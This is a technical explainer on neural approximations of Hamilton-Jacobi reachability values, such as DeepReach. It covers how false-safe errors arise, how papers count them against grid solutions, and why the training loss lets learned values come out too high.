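# How neural reachability approximations mislabel unsafe states as safe

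## Reachability values, grid solutions and neural substitutes

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method in control theory for finding the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. The machine might be a car, a drone or a pair of aircraft, and failure is whatever its designer rules out, most often a collision. The method uses a model of how the machine moves to compute a number, called the value, for every state. A positive value means that some way of steering still keeps the machine out of failure, while a value of zero or below means that no way of steering is certain to. The slope of the value also gives the best command, the input that makes the value rise fastest. Engineers use the value and this command as a check on controllers that come without guarantees, such as learned driving policies.

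The exact computation is feasible only for systems with a handful of state variables. For larger systems, *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trained a neural network to approximate the result. The network's output can be wrong, and if it is positive at a state from which a crash is already unavoidable, a machine that relies on it gets no warning.

### The value function and its equation

The model has the form ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions, headings and speeds. The control u is the input the machine sets within fixed limits, and the disturbance d is a bounded input it does not set, such as wind or the manoeuvres of another vehicle. The designer also supplies a margin function l(x), usually the signed distance to the forbidden region, which is negative inside that region. The failure set consists of the states where l(x) ≤ 0.

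Whether the machine ends up in the failure set is a yes-or-no matter, which is awkward to compute with. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the way round this: replace the yes-or-no contest between control and disturbance with a contest over a quantity whose final score also settles the original question. For collision avoidance the quantity is the smallest margin along the trajectory:

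V(x, τ) = inf over d, sup over u, of min { l(x(s)) : 0 ≤ s ≤ τ }

where x(s) is the state s seconds after starting from x, and τ is the time-to-go, the length of the horizon still ahead. The control pushes the smallest margin as high as possible and the disturbance pushes it as low as possible. The disturbance has a slight edge, because it may react to the control applied up to the present instant, though not to later ones. Real wind does no such thing, but a machine that survives an opponent with that advantage survives any disturbance within the bounds.

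Since the minimum runs over the whole horizon, even a brief touch of the failure set makes V zero or negative, even if the machine then leaves the set. The states with V(x, τ) ≤ 0 form the unsafe set, which most papers call the backward reachable tube. Its boundary is the zero level set, V = 0.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that using the sign of V to classify states as doomed or safe generally requires two conditions that older proofs omitted. The failure set must include its edge, and the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push only at full strength left or full strength right, and the controller can escape from some states where V = 0. Both conditions hold in all the examples below.

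V satisfies a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min { −∂V/∂τ + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, τ) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

The Hamiltonian H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) is the highest rate of change of V that the control can achieve through the machine's motion against the worst disturbance.

A minimum of two expressions is zero when neither is negative and at least one is zero. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, call the two expressions the differential branch and the obstacle branch. The obstacle branch, l − V, keeps the value from exceeding the present margin, because the smallest margin on a trajectory cannot be larger than the margin at its start. It is zero where the machine is already as close to failure as it will get. The differential branch, −∂V/∂τ + H, is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory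 when both sides act optimally. It is zero where the smallest margin still lies ahead, because that margin stays the same as the machine moves and the remaining time decreases. The condition at τ = 0 sets the value equal to the margin, because no time is left.

V can have creases, where it has no gradient. "Solution" therefore means viscosity solution, a definition that allows creases and that only V satisfies.

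The best control is the u that attains the maximum in H. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to use this control, which is in a safety filter. An ordinary controller drives the machine until the value falls to a threshold, typically zero, and then the best control takes over.

Papers use different sign and time conventions, so they are easy to misread when compared. From here on, positive values are safe, zero counts as unsafe, and τ is the time remaining. Wang and colleagues count V = 0 as safe, as does *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026). Bansal and Tomlin use clock time t, which runs up to a final time T, so τ = T − t and the time derivative changes sign. Givens and colleagues multiply the equation by −1 and write a max where others write a min. When l ≤ 0 marks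 a goal instead of an obstacle, low values are desirable, so Lin and Bansal (2022) reverse the inequalities for that case in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*.

### A car braking for a wall

The reachability problem for a car near a wall is simple enough to solve by hand. The car has position p and velocity v, the wall is at p = 0, and negative v means the car is moving towards the wall. The driver chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1, and there is no disturbance, so ṗ = v and v̇ = u. The margin is l = p.

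The acceleration never exceeds 1, so whatever the driver does, the velocity after s seconds is at most v + s. Integrating this bound shows that the position is at most p + vs + s²/2. Full braking (u = 1) attains the position bound at every instant, so it also maximizes the smallest position along the way. It is therefore an optimal control, and V is the lowest point of the curve p + vs + s²/2.

If v ≥ 0, the lowest point is the start and V = p. If v < 0, the curve bottoms out after |v| seconds, when the car comes to rest at p − v²/2. One formula covers both cases:

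V = p − min(v, 0)²/2

It requires a horizon of at least |v|. If the horizon τ is shorter, the car is still moving towards the wall at time τ, and V = p + vτ + τ²/2, which is larger.

Setting V = 0 for a car moving towards the wall gives the boundary p = v²/2, which is the ordinary stopping distance. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) contains the same formula for a particle approaching a barrier. A car at v = −2 needs 2 units to stop. At p = 2.5 its value is 0.5, and it can stop half a unit short of the wall. At p = 1.5 its value is −0.5, and it hits the wall at speed 1 under full braking, even though its present margin of 1.5 is positive.

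In this solution, the differential branch is zero for v < 0, because the slopes ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = |v| give H = v + |v| = 0. For v ≥ 0, the value equals the margin, so the obstacle branch is zero.

The input u enters H only through the product u · ∂V/∂v, so the best input is 1 when the slope ∂V/∂v is positive and −1 when it is negative. Only the sign of the slope matters, so a slope of 0.01 results in the same full braking as a slope of 2. When the car is moving away from the wall, the slope is zero and all inputs are equally good at that instant.

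### Computing the value on a grid

Most systems have no such formula, so a level-set solver computes V numerically. Weekly and Bayen (2026) implement the standard method in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. The solver covers the state space with a regular grid and sets the value at each node to the margin l, which is exact at τ = 0. It then estimates the gradient at each node from the neighbouring nodes, finds the best control and worst disturbance for that gradient, and adds H times a small time step to the value. If the result exceeds the previous value, the solver restores the previous value. Wang and colleagues describe a version that caps the result at l instead. Each pass lengthens the horizon by one time step, and the solver stops at the chosen τ or when the values converge.

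For the braking car at v = −1, the slope in p is 1 and the slope in v is 0 on the first pass, so H = −1 and the value drops at the full closing speed, as if the car had no brakes. After that pass, nodes with a faster approach have lower values than their slower neighbours, so the slope in v is no longer zero and braking enters the calculation. The rate of decline then shrinks steadily to zero as τ goes from 0 to 1, and the value settles at p − 1/2.

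A grid solution converges to the true V as the grid gets finer, provided the difference scheme is suitable. It is still an approximation, but Wang and colleagues consider it the closest practical one when no formula for V exists, so researchers use it as ground truth for judging neural networks.

The problem is that a grid with N nodes along each axis needs Nⁿ nodes for a system with n state variables. At 101 nodes per axis, three dimensions take about a million nodes, six take about a trillion (some four terabytes at four bytes per value), and nine take about 10¹⁸. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, because the scheme becomes unstable if the step is too long for the spacing.

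Faster hardware shortens the computation, but Weekly and Bayen note that it still grows exponentially with dimension. Their solver, written for graphics processors, takes 102 milliseconds on a three-dimensional problem with 101 nodes per axis and 0.22 seconds on a four-dimensional problem with only 51 nodes per axis. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions. Their five-dimensional model of a car on a race track needed roughly 159 million nodes, even with only 13 along the speed axis.

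### DeepReach: a network in place of the grid

DeepReach stores no table of values. Its network takes a state and a time as input and returns a learned value, V_θ(x, τ), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The obvious way to train it would be to show it correct values, but in high dimensions nobody has any. Bansal and Tomlin use the equation itself as the teacher. At a sampled point they compute the residual, the amount by which the learned value fails the equation:

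r = min { −∂V_θ/∂τ + H(x, ∇V_θ), l(x) − V_θ }

Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink both |r| and |V_θ(x, 0) − l(x)|, with a weighting factor to balance the two. The second term ties the network to the margin at τ = 0. Without it, the network could reach zero residual by outputting any constant lower than every margin in the region, which would label every state unsafe. Training compares V_θ with V only at τ = 0.

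The residual and the control both contain derivatives of the network, so Bansal and Tomlin use sine units, whose derivatives are also smooth waves, instead of the more common ReLU units. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant on each piece and jump between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin's network has three layers of 512 units.

Training starts with short times-to-go because the value at a long time-to-go depends on the values at shorter ones. In the three-dimensional test, the network first fits the margin at τ = 0 for 10,000 iterations. Over another 100,000 iterations, training gradually extends the range of times to the full horizon, so that information spreads backwards from the terminal time. Each iteration draws about 65,000 states uniformly at random from a box. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles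 took 20. Bansal and Tomlin's explanation is that the computation needed depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of dimensions. They do not expect this to avoid exponential growth in general.

*Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (Singh, Feng and Bansal, 2024) removes the need to balance the two loss terms. Its variant, ExactBC, sets V_θ(x, τ) = l(x) + τ · N_θ(x, τ), where N_θ is the raw output of the network. At τ = 0 the second term vanishes, so the terminal condition holds whatever the weights are, and only the residual remains to train on. Some later papers, including that of Givens and colleagues, use "DeepReach" to mean this version. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) lists other variants that add a second source of guidance, either from quickly solved linear problems or from model predictive control,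 which plans ahead by optimising over a model.

A learned value can have the wrong sign in either direction. A false-safe state has V ≤ 0 but a positive learned value, while a false-unsafe state has V > 0 but a learned value of zero or below. Givens and colleagues call a false-safe state a false negative because they treat "unsafe" as the positive finding. The same state would be a false positive if "safe" were the positive finding. The gradient of the learned value, V_θ, also yields an induced controller, which picks the input that most increases V_θ at each state. Its commands can be wrong even where the sign of V_θ is right. One way to check them is with a rollout, a simulated trajectory from a chosen starting state under a given controller.

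### Two test systems: Air3D and Dubins3D

Both systems have three state variables, few enough for a grid solution to compare with the network.

Air3D is a chase between two identical vehicles at constant speed. The evader's turn rate ω_e is the control, and the pursuer's turn rate ω_p is the disturbance. Only their relative placement matters, so the state consists of the pursuer's position as seen from the evader, x₁ ahead and x₂ to the side, and the relative heading x₃:

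ẋ₁ = −v_e + v_p cos x₃ + ω_e x₂  
ẋ₂ = v_p sin x₃ − ω_e x₁  
ẋ₃ = ω_p − ω_e

Failure means that the pursuer and evader come within a distance β of each other, so l = √(x₁² + x₂²) − β. Bansal and Tomlin set both speeds to 0.75 m/s, the largest turn rate to 3 rad/s, β to 0.25 m and the horizon to 1 second. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the slopes of V in the three variables, the turning terms in the Hamiltonian are +3|V₁x₂ − V₂x₁ − V₃| for the evader and −3|V₃| for the pursuer. (The DeepReach paper reverses these signs, apparently by mistake, since the definition of H gives the ones here.) The evader's best move is always to turn at the full rate, in a direction that depends only on the sign of V₁x₂ − V₂x₁ − V₃.

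The game is a popular benchmark because its unsafe set has an almost analytical solution but an awkward shape, nonconvex and creased in places. Papers that use the name Air3D can choose different parameters. Weekly and Bayen's version has speeds of 5 m/s, a maximum turn rate of 1 rad/s, a collision radius of 5 m and a horizon of 2 seconds.

Dubins3D has one car and no opponent. The car drives at constant speed v, can steer but not brake, and must stay out of a disc of radius R around the origin:

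ṗ_x = v cos θ, ṗ_y = v sin θ, θ̇ = u, with l = √(p_x² + p_y²) − R

Lin and Bansal use a speed of v = 0.6 m/s, a turn rate between −1.1 and 1.1 rad/s, and a disc of radius R = 0.25 m. At the maximum turn rate, the car follows a circle of radius 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55 m, which is more than twice the radius of the disc. A car heading straight for the disc's centre does best to turn as hard as it can, and it avoids the disc only if it starts more than about 0.58 m from the centre, or 0.33 m from the edge.

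On that head-on line, turning left and turning right are equally good, and V has a crease. As the heading crosses the line from right to left, the slope of V in θ jumps from negative to positive, and the best command jumps from full right to full left. A network of sine units is smooth, so it can only approximate the crease with a rounded curve.

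## How wrongly labelled states are counted against a grid solution

For a system with two or three state variables, finding a network's wrong labels is straightforward. A level-set solver computes V on a grid up to the chosen horizon. A researcher then compares the learned value with the grid value, either at the grid's nodes or at random states between them, where the grid value is interpolated. The signs of the two values sort each state into one of four groups: unsafe in both solutions, safe in both, false-safe or false-unsafe.

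Papers divide the four counts by different totals to get a score, so the same network can have a false-safe rate of 0.22% or 0.02%.

### Rates and their denominators

Givens and colleagues compared several networks with a grid solution of Air3D that has 81 nodes per axis. For DeepReach, they report a false-safe rate of 0.0022, a false-unsafe rate of 0.0059 and an overlap of 0.939, each averaged over five training runs. The overlap, also called intersection over union, is the volume that both solutions label unsafe divided by the volume that at least one labels unsafe. The true unsafe set fills 0.0863 of the box of states.

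These four numbers are enough to work out the denominators. Suppose the false-safe rate is a share of the truly unsafe states, and the false-unsafe rate is a share of the truly safe ones. Of a million states spread evenly over the box, 86,300 are unsafe and 913,700 are safe. That makes 0.0022 × 86,300 ≈ 190 false-safe states and 0.0059 × 913,700 ≈ 5,390 false-unsafe states. The overlap is then

(86,300 − 190) / (86,300 + 5,390) = 0.939

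which matches the published figure. If both rates were shares of the whole box, the overlap would be 0.912. The results for MADR, a variant of DeepReach with added guidance from model predictive control, are a sharper test because its false-safe rate is twelve times higher, at 0.0266. Shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe states give MADR's published overlap of 0.952, while shares of the whole box would give 0.68.

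The same million states produce quite different scores for DeepReach:

| Measure | Calculation | DeepReach on Air3D |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe rate | false-safe ÷ truly unsafe | 0.22% |
| False-safe share of the box | false-safe ÷ all states | 0.019% |
| False-safe share of "safe" labels | false-safe ÷ states with a positive learned value | 0.021% |
| False-unsafe rate | false-unsafe ÷ truly safe | 0.59% |
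| Volume error | all wrong labels ÷ all states | 0.56% |
| Overlap of unsafe sets | unsafe in both ÷ unsafe in either | 0.939 |
| Overlap of safe sets | safe in both ÷ safe in either | 0.994 |

Authors disagree on which of these to use. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of false-safe states by the number of states labelled "safe", and measures overlap on the safe sets. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) uses "relative volume error" to mean one minus the overlap, so its denominator is the union of the two sets.

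An operator would want to know the share of "safe" labels that are wrong, since it is the chance that a positive value is mistaken. But this share depends on how much empty space the box contains. Doubling the box by adding only distant, easily safe states would roughly halve it, even if the network near the boundary stayed the same. The share of truly unsafe states that are labelled safe would remain at 0.22%, which makes it the better figure for comparing networks.

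### What the scores leave out

A network can get a false-safe rate of zero by labelling every state unsafe. This happened in one test by Givens and colleagues, who trained a network with a loss that pushed its values down and did nothing to stop them from falling too far. The network's false-safe rate was 0, its false-unsafe rate was 1, and its overlap was 0.086, which is the volume of the true unsafe set.

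Recovery has the opposite weakness. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) defines it as the fraction of the true safe set that a model labels safe, so a network that labels everything safe gets a perfect 1. In the paper's tests on a Dubins car among round obstacles, one of the networks, OCR, had a recovery of at least 0.992 in all nine main settings but also had false-safe states in every scene.

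Overlap and volume error count both false-safe and false-unsafe states, but they don't show which kind is more common. Suppose DeepReach's errors on Air3D were reversed, with 5,390 false-safe states and 190 false-unsafe ones. The volume error would still be 0.56%, and the overlap would only drop from 0.939 to 0.935, but the false-safe rate would rise from 0.22% to 6.2%.

None of these scores depends on how wrong the learned value is. A state that misses safety by a millimetre counts as much as one headed for the centre of an obstacle. Volume scores also don't capture the shape of the boundary, so Lee and colleagues measured the boundary directly as well. They found position errors and topological mismatches (a different number of pieces or holes) that volume scores can miss.

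### Mean squared error and the 2020 DeepReach results

Mean squared error is the average of (V_θ − V)² over the tested states. It measures the size of the errors but ignores their sign and location. An error of 0.01 at every state gives a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ whether the learned value is too high or too low, although only values that are too high can create false-safe states. An error of 0.25 on 0.16% of the states and none elsewhere also gives 10⁻⁴. A network that returned exactly 2V would label every state correctly but have a large mean squared error. The relative L² error in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) is a rescaled version with the same limitations.

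Bansal and Tomlin used mean squared error in their 2020 tests of DeepReach. On Air3D they report 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against the nearly analytical solution and 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ against a grid solution with 101 nodes per axis. If the value function is in metres, like the margin, these correspond to typical errors of about 1.4 and 1.0 cm, compared with a collision radius of 25 cm.

They also report a volume error of 0.43%. Their definition starts with unsafe states that the network marks safe, but then adds "and vice-versa", so the figure covers mistakes in both directions. It does not name a denominator, and the meaning changes a lot with the choice. The following estimates assume that the true unsafe set fills 0.0863 of the box, as it does for Givens and colleagues:

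- **The whole box.** Out of a million states, 4,300 have the wrong label. That is 5% of the size of the unsafe set, and the overlap is about 0.95. The false-safe rate could be anything from 0, if all the errors are false-unsafe, to 5%, if all are false-safe.
- **The true unsafe set.** Only about 370 states in a million have the wrong label, and the false-safe rate is at most 0.43%.
- **The union of the true and learned unsafe sets.** The overlap is 0.996, and the number of wrong labels is again about 370.

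The 2020 figure of 0.43% is most plausibly a share of the whole box, because it is then close to the 0.56% that follows from the 2026 results for DeepReach. With either of the other denominators, the 2020 network would have been about 15 times as accurate as the 2026 one. This is only an inference, since the 2026 network is the ExactBC variant and had a shorter training run. Under any of the three readings, 0.43% is not a false-safe rate and is not comparable with one.

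### Doomed states and states that the controller loses

When a paper reports errors, an "unsafe" state can be one from which no controller is certain to avoid failure (V ≤ 0), or one from which some controller would avoid failure but the induced controller crashes. Comparison with a grid solution detects the first kind, while a rollout only shows whether one particular controller crashed.

For a system without a disturbance, there is a simple relation between the two. Let J_θ(x) be the smallest margin along the rollout from x under the induced controller. Then:

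V(x) is the highest smallest margin that any input signal can achieve from x.  
The rollout applies one such signal, so J_θ(x) ≤ V(x).

Lin and Bansal use this inequality to prove that states which pass their rollout test are safe. If a rollout succeeds, then J_θ > 0, so V > 0 and the starting state is savable. If a rollout crashes, V could still be positive. Every rollout from a doomed state crashes, but some rollouts from savable states crash too, so a count of crashes overstates the number of doomed states.

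In the earlier braking car example, the true value at p = 2.5 and v = −2 is 0.5, and the car can still stop. If a network also returns 0.5 there, but its slope in v is slightly negative from that point on, the induced controller accelerates towards the wall and crashes. A rollout test would record the state as wrongly labelled safe, even though the label was right and the error was in the network's command.

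Published error rates often mix errors in the value function with errors in the controller. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) counts a state as a false positive if it is labelled "safe" but the rollout from it fails, except on a system where the true value is available. For one task, the paper attributes the reported rate to flaws in the controller over a long horizon rather than to a value function that is far too optimistic. Similarly, the "actual" safe set in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* consists of the states that the learned controller keeps safe, so the paper's overlap score tests the value function and the controller together.

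When there is a disturbance, the inequality holds only if the rollout uses the worst-case disturbance. In Air3D, a pursuer that flies straight may let the evader escape from a state where an optimal pursuer would catch it. J_θ is then greater than V, and the rollout labels an unsafe state as safe instead of labelling a safe state as unsafe.

### How far to trust the grid

The grid solution, which the counts above treat as the truth, also contains errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that these errors are not guaranteed to be conservative, so a grid can also label an unsafe state safe. The classical error bound, due to Crandall and Lions, shrinks with the square root of the time step, so halving the bound requires a time step one quarter as long. If the grid spacing shrinks in proportion, a three-dimensional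 grid needs 64 times as many nodes.

Measured errors are usually much smaller than one grid cell. Air3D is a good place to measure them because Merz solved the game in 1972. Mitchell (2020) describes the solution in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*. At each relative heading, the boundary of the unsafe set consists of part of the collision circle and two curves that leave it tangentially and meet at a point. Formulas give every point on the curves except the meeting point, which requires solving two trigonometric equations numerically, so Mitchell calls the solution "almost analytic". The solution applies only if the two vehicles are identical, and it gives the boundary but not the value of V anywhere else.

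The meeting points form a crease, and this is where grids do worst. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, evaluated grid solutions of the game at 238,597 points on the true boundary, where the value should be zero. His vehicles move at 5 units per second, turn at up to 1 rad/s and collide within 5 units. DeepReach's version is the same game with lengths 20 times smaller and turns three times faster, so his errors can be converted to its scale. (His unsafe set stops growing after about 2.6 seconds, which corresponds to 0.87 seconds in DeepReach's version. A horizon of 1 second is therefore long enough for Merz's solution to apply.)

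On that scale, Mitchell's grid with about 100 cells along its longest axis has a spacing of 1.3 cm. The average error is 0.02 cm and the root mean square error is 0.07 cm, but the largest error is 1.4 cm, slightly more than a full cell. Refining the grid from 50 to 159 cells along that axis cut the average error by a factor of seven, but the largest error only by about half. These figures are for a high-order scheme, which estimates slopes from several neighbours on each side. With a simpler first-order scheme, the average error was close to a full cell and the largest was more than two cells. The accuracy of a reference solution therefore depends on the scheme as well as the number of nodes.

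At a crease, the solver gets different slopes from the neighbouring nodes on each side. It also adds a little smoothing, called numerical dissipation, to keep the computation stable, and too much of it rounds off sharp corners. If a corner of the unsafe set that points outward is rounded off, the unsafe states in it are labelled safe. A network of smooth sine units may well round off the same corner, in which case both solutions give those states the same wrong label and the comparison finds no error.

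For Air3D, a good grid is still accurate enough to judge DeepReach over most of the boundary. The network's root mean square error there is about 1.4 cm, some 20 times that of Mitchell's grid. The two errors are comparable only near the crease. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) reports similar results for a four-dimensional system, where the largest boundary error was within one grid spacing and the average was about a tenth of that.

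Jang and Xiao allow for grid error by counting a state as false-safe only if it is unsafe by more than the grid's tolerance. This avoids counting the solver's errors as the network's, but it also leaves out real network errors in a thin layer along the boundary.

In five dimensions the reference is much weaker. Singh and colleagues tested ExactBC on a bicycle-like robot among five obstacles. The robot's state has two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle. Their grid had 51 × 51 × 12 × 12 × 51 nodes, the most that fitted in memory. This is about 19 million nodes, an eighth of the number that Wang and colleagues used for their five-dimensional car. If the axes follow the order in which the paper lists the states, speed and heading have only 12 nodes each, and the solver has to interpolate between them. Twelve headings around a full circle are 30 degrees apart. At 3.6 m/s,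 two robots that drive straight from the same point with headings 30 degrees apart are 1.9 metres apart after the one-second horizon, almost twice the robot's 1-metre wheelbase.

Singh and colleagues call this grid a coarse approximation of the ground truth. ExactBC captured 95.05% of the true volume as measured on the grid, and the original DeepReach captured 92.39%. Because the grid points are so widely spaced, a gap of less than three percentage points is weak evidence that one network is better.

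A test that does not use the grid showed a much larger difference between the two networks. It raises the threshold for calling a state safe until rollouts from the remaining states almost never fail. After this correction, ExactBC could still label 61.12% of the state space safe, compared with 41.4% for DeepReach. The difference is larger because the correction applies one threshold everywhere. A large error in one small region, such as a narrow gap between obstacles, therefore reduces the volume labelled safe across the whole state space, but has little effect on the volume comparison.

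### Air6D: the same game with six state variables

Beyond five or six dimensions, researchers usually have no grid solution. Air6D avoids this problem by restating a three-dimensional problem in six dimensions. It is the Air3D game with each vehicle's position and heading given on a fixed map, which makes six state variables. Each vehicle follows the usual equations of a car at constant speed, and the margin is still the distance between the two vehicles minus the collision radius.

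Where the vehicles are on the map makes no difference to the game. Moving both of them by the same amount, or rotating the whole scene, leaves the distance between them and their possible manoeuvres unchanged. The six-dimensional value is therefore equal to the Air3D value at the corresponding relative state. If the evader is at (x_e, y_e) with heading θ_e, and the pursuer is at (x_p, y_p) with heading θ_p, that state is:

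x₁ = (x_p − x_e) cos θ_e + (y_p − y_e) sin θ_e  
x₂ = −(x_p − x_e) sin θ_e + (y_p − y_e) cos θ_e  
x₃ = θ_p − θ_e

A researcher samples six-dimensional states, evaluates the network on all six numbers, converts each state with these formulas, and looks up its true value on the three-dimensional grid. Givens and colleagues did this for 395,678 states.

Bansal and Tomlin found that DeepReach did almost as well on the six-dimensional version as on the original. Its mean squared error against the nearly analytical solution was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the original, and training took 17 hours instead of 16. This fits their view that the difficulty depends on how complicated V is, since V is equally complicated in both versions. But Air6D is a limited test because, although the network has to learn that only the relative state matters, the function it learns still varies in only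 three independent ways. A six-dimensional system without such symmetry could be much harder.

Error rates on Air3D and Air6D are also not directly comparable, even though the game is the same. The true unsafe set makes up 0.0863 of the tested volume in Air3D and 0.0736 in Air6D, presumably because sampling two positions on a map, as Air6D does, gives a different mix of relative positions than sampling the relative position itself. A network that made the same mistakes at every relative state could therefore have a different false-safe rate in each version.

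## How training produces values that are too high

Training lowers DeepReach's average residual at sampled points. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) reports that this average can be low while the learned value is far from the true value. The loss ignores the sign of the residual, which determines whether the learned value ends up too high or too low. It also measures the average residual, while a safety guarantee depends on the maximum.

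### What the sign of the residual means

The residual defined earlier is the smaller of the two branches of the equation. To see which errors raise the value, it helps to take the branches separately and reverse their signs, as Givens and colleagues do. From here on, r stands for the differential branch alone:

r = ∂V_θ/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_θ)

As the horizon gets longer, the machine has more time to reach an unsafe state, so the true value falls or stays the same. The first term of r is the rate at which the learned value changes with the horizon, and H is the rate at which it should change given the machine's motion. If r is positive, the learned value falls too slowly and tends to end up too high. A negative r does not cause this error. The obstacle branch can also produce a value that is too high, when V_θ is greater than the present margin l.

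DeepReach's loss is the average of |max(r, V_θ − l)|. Because of the absolute value, an r of 0.05 adds as much to the loss as an r of −0.05 wherever r is the larger term. Givens and colleagues counted how often the trained networks erred in the dangerous direction, with either r or V_θ − l above zero. DeepReach's networks did so at 25% of sampled points on Air3D and at between 49% and 52% on three larger systems (Air6D, a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, and a thirteen-dimensional quadrotor).

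### How a positive residual limits the error

The size of r does limit how optimistic the network can be. Suppose that the terminal condition holds, that V_θ ≤ l everywhere, and that r ≤ δ at every state and every time up to the horizon. Then

V_θ(x, τ) ≤ V(x, τ) + δτ

The proof uses the comparison principle, which for this equation says that a function W with W ≤ l and r ≤ 0 everywhere cannot exceed V. For a smooth W, the reason is easy to see. Start the machine at x with time τ to go, and let it use the input that most increases W at each instant. After s seconds, W changes at the rate

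d/ds W(x(s), τ − s) = −∂W/∂τ + ∇W · f ≥ −∂W/∂τ + H = −r ≥ 0

The first inequality holds because the control attains the maximum in H and no disturbance can push the rate below the minimum. So W never falls along the trajectory. Since W ≤ l, the margin never drops below the starting value W(x, τ). V is the largest minimum margin that any controller can guarantee, so it is at least W(x, τ). The theory of viscosity solutions extends this result to functions that are not differentiable everywhere.

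For the learned value V_θ, let W = V_θ − δτ. Subtracting δτ does not change the slopes in x and lowers the slope in τ by δ, so the residual of W is r − δ, which is zero or negative. W is also no greater than l. The comparison principle then gives the bound V_θ − δτ ≤ V.

Suppose a network has learned, without any error, the value for the braking car with brakes 10% stronger than the real ones. At v = −2 and with 2 seconds to go, it returns p − v²/2.2, or about p − 1.82, while the true value is p − 2. A car at p = 1.9 cannot stop in time, with V = −0.1, but its learned value is 0.08.

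With the real brakes in the Hamiltonian, the residual is |v| − |v|/1.1, which is about 0.18 at v = −2 and smaller at lower speeds. So δ = 0.18, and the bound on the error is 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. The actual error is 0.18, half the bound, because the residual shrinks as the car slows down. Adding up the residual over the two seconds of braking gives exactly this error. More generally, the proof shows that the learned value at a state can exceed V by no more than the residual accumulated along the trajectory from that state.

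### Why a small average is not enough

The bound requires r ≤ δ everywhere, but training only makes its average over samples small. Suppose r is 0.5 in a region that fills 1% of the box and zero elsewhere. The average is only 0.005, but if a machine takes 0.4 seconds to cross the region, the learned value at its starting state can be 0.2 too high. That state may lie well outside the region, where the residual is zero, so checking the residual there would not reveal the error.

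Sampling more densely helps in low dimensions. In the three-dimensional Air3D problem, a region one tenth as wide as the box in each direction fills a thousandth of the volume, so about 65 of the 65,536 points in each training iteration fall inside it. For the thirteen-dimensional quadrotor, such a region fills 10⁻¹³ of the volume. Givens and colleagues drew about 7 billion points over the whole training run, so the chance that any of them fell in a given region of this size is less than one in a thousand. The network has to generalize to that region from points elsewhere, which it often does well but is not guaranteed to do.

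Feng and colleagues trained a DeepReach network on a simple system, a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 metres apart. The drone's state is its height, its vertical speed and a constant that sets its thrust strength. The network satisfied the terminal condition exactly, and its mean squared error against a grid solution was 7.81. With the margin in metres, that is a typical error of 2.8 metres, nearly the full height of the space. They describe the learned safe set as dramatically overoptimistic.

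On a model race car with seven state variables, the same kind of network's learned value stayed at its starting point, l, so the network labelled every state outside the failure set safe. The loss partly explains why. If V_θ = l, the obstacle branch is zero everywhere, and r = −H(x, ∇l). The loss is then nonzero only at states where the car cannot, at that instant, avoid getting closer to the edge of the track.

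Feng and colleagues added labels from model predictive control to pull the network away from such answers. For the drone, they picked 300 starting states. From each one, they tried 100 random control sequences in each of ten rounds and kept the sequence whose smallest margin was largest. Including the states along the best trajectories, they had about 10,000 labels. Because this search can miss the best sequence but cannot find anything better, any errors in its labels make them too low, apart from the effect of the finite time step. The mean squared error fell to 0.009. In a final training phase, they also multiplied the penalty for states that the network classified as safe but the label marked as unsafe.

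Such labels correct large errors, but the remaining errors can still go in either direction. MADR, which uses this kind of guidance and adds an adversarial disturbance, still had violations at 48% to 50% of the points that Givens and colleagues sampled.

### Errors in the terminal condition

The original DeepReach has a further source of error, because its terminal condition is only a penalty, which the network can trade against the residual. If V_θ exceeds l by up to η anywhere, the same proof, with W = V_θ − δτ − η, gives

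V_θ ≤ V + δτ + η

An error at τ = 0 therefore adds to the error from the residual, and a longer horizon does not remove it. Singh and colleagues point out that the terminal values also shift during training. Every other value depends on them, so the network is learning from a changing target.

ExactBC removes this error by setting V_θ = l + τ · N_θ. At τ = 0, the slope of V_θ in τ is then N_θ, the network's raw output, which can be large when the starting weights are random. Singh and colleagues therefore train the network to output values near zero at τ = 0 before training it on the residual.

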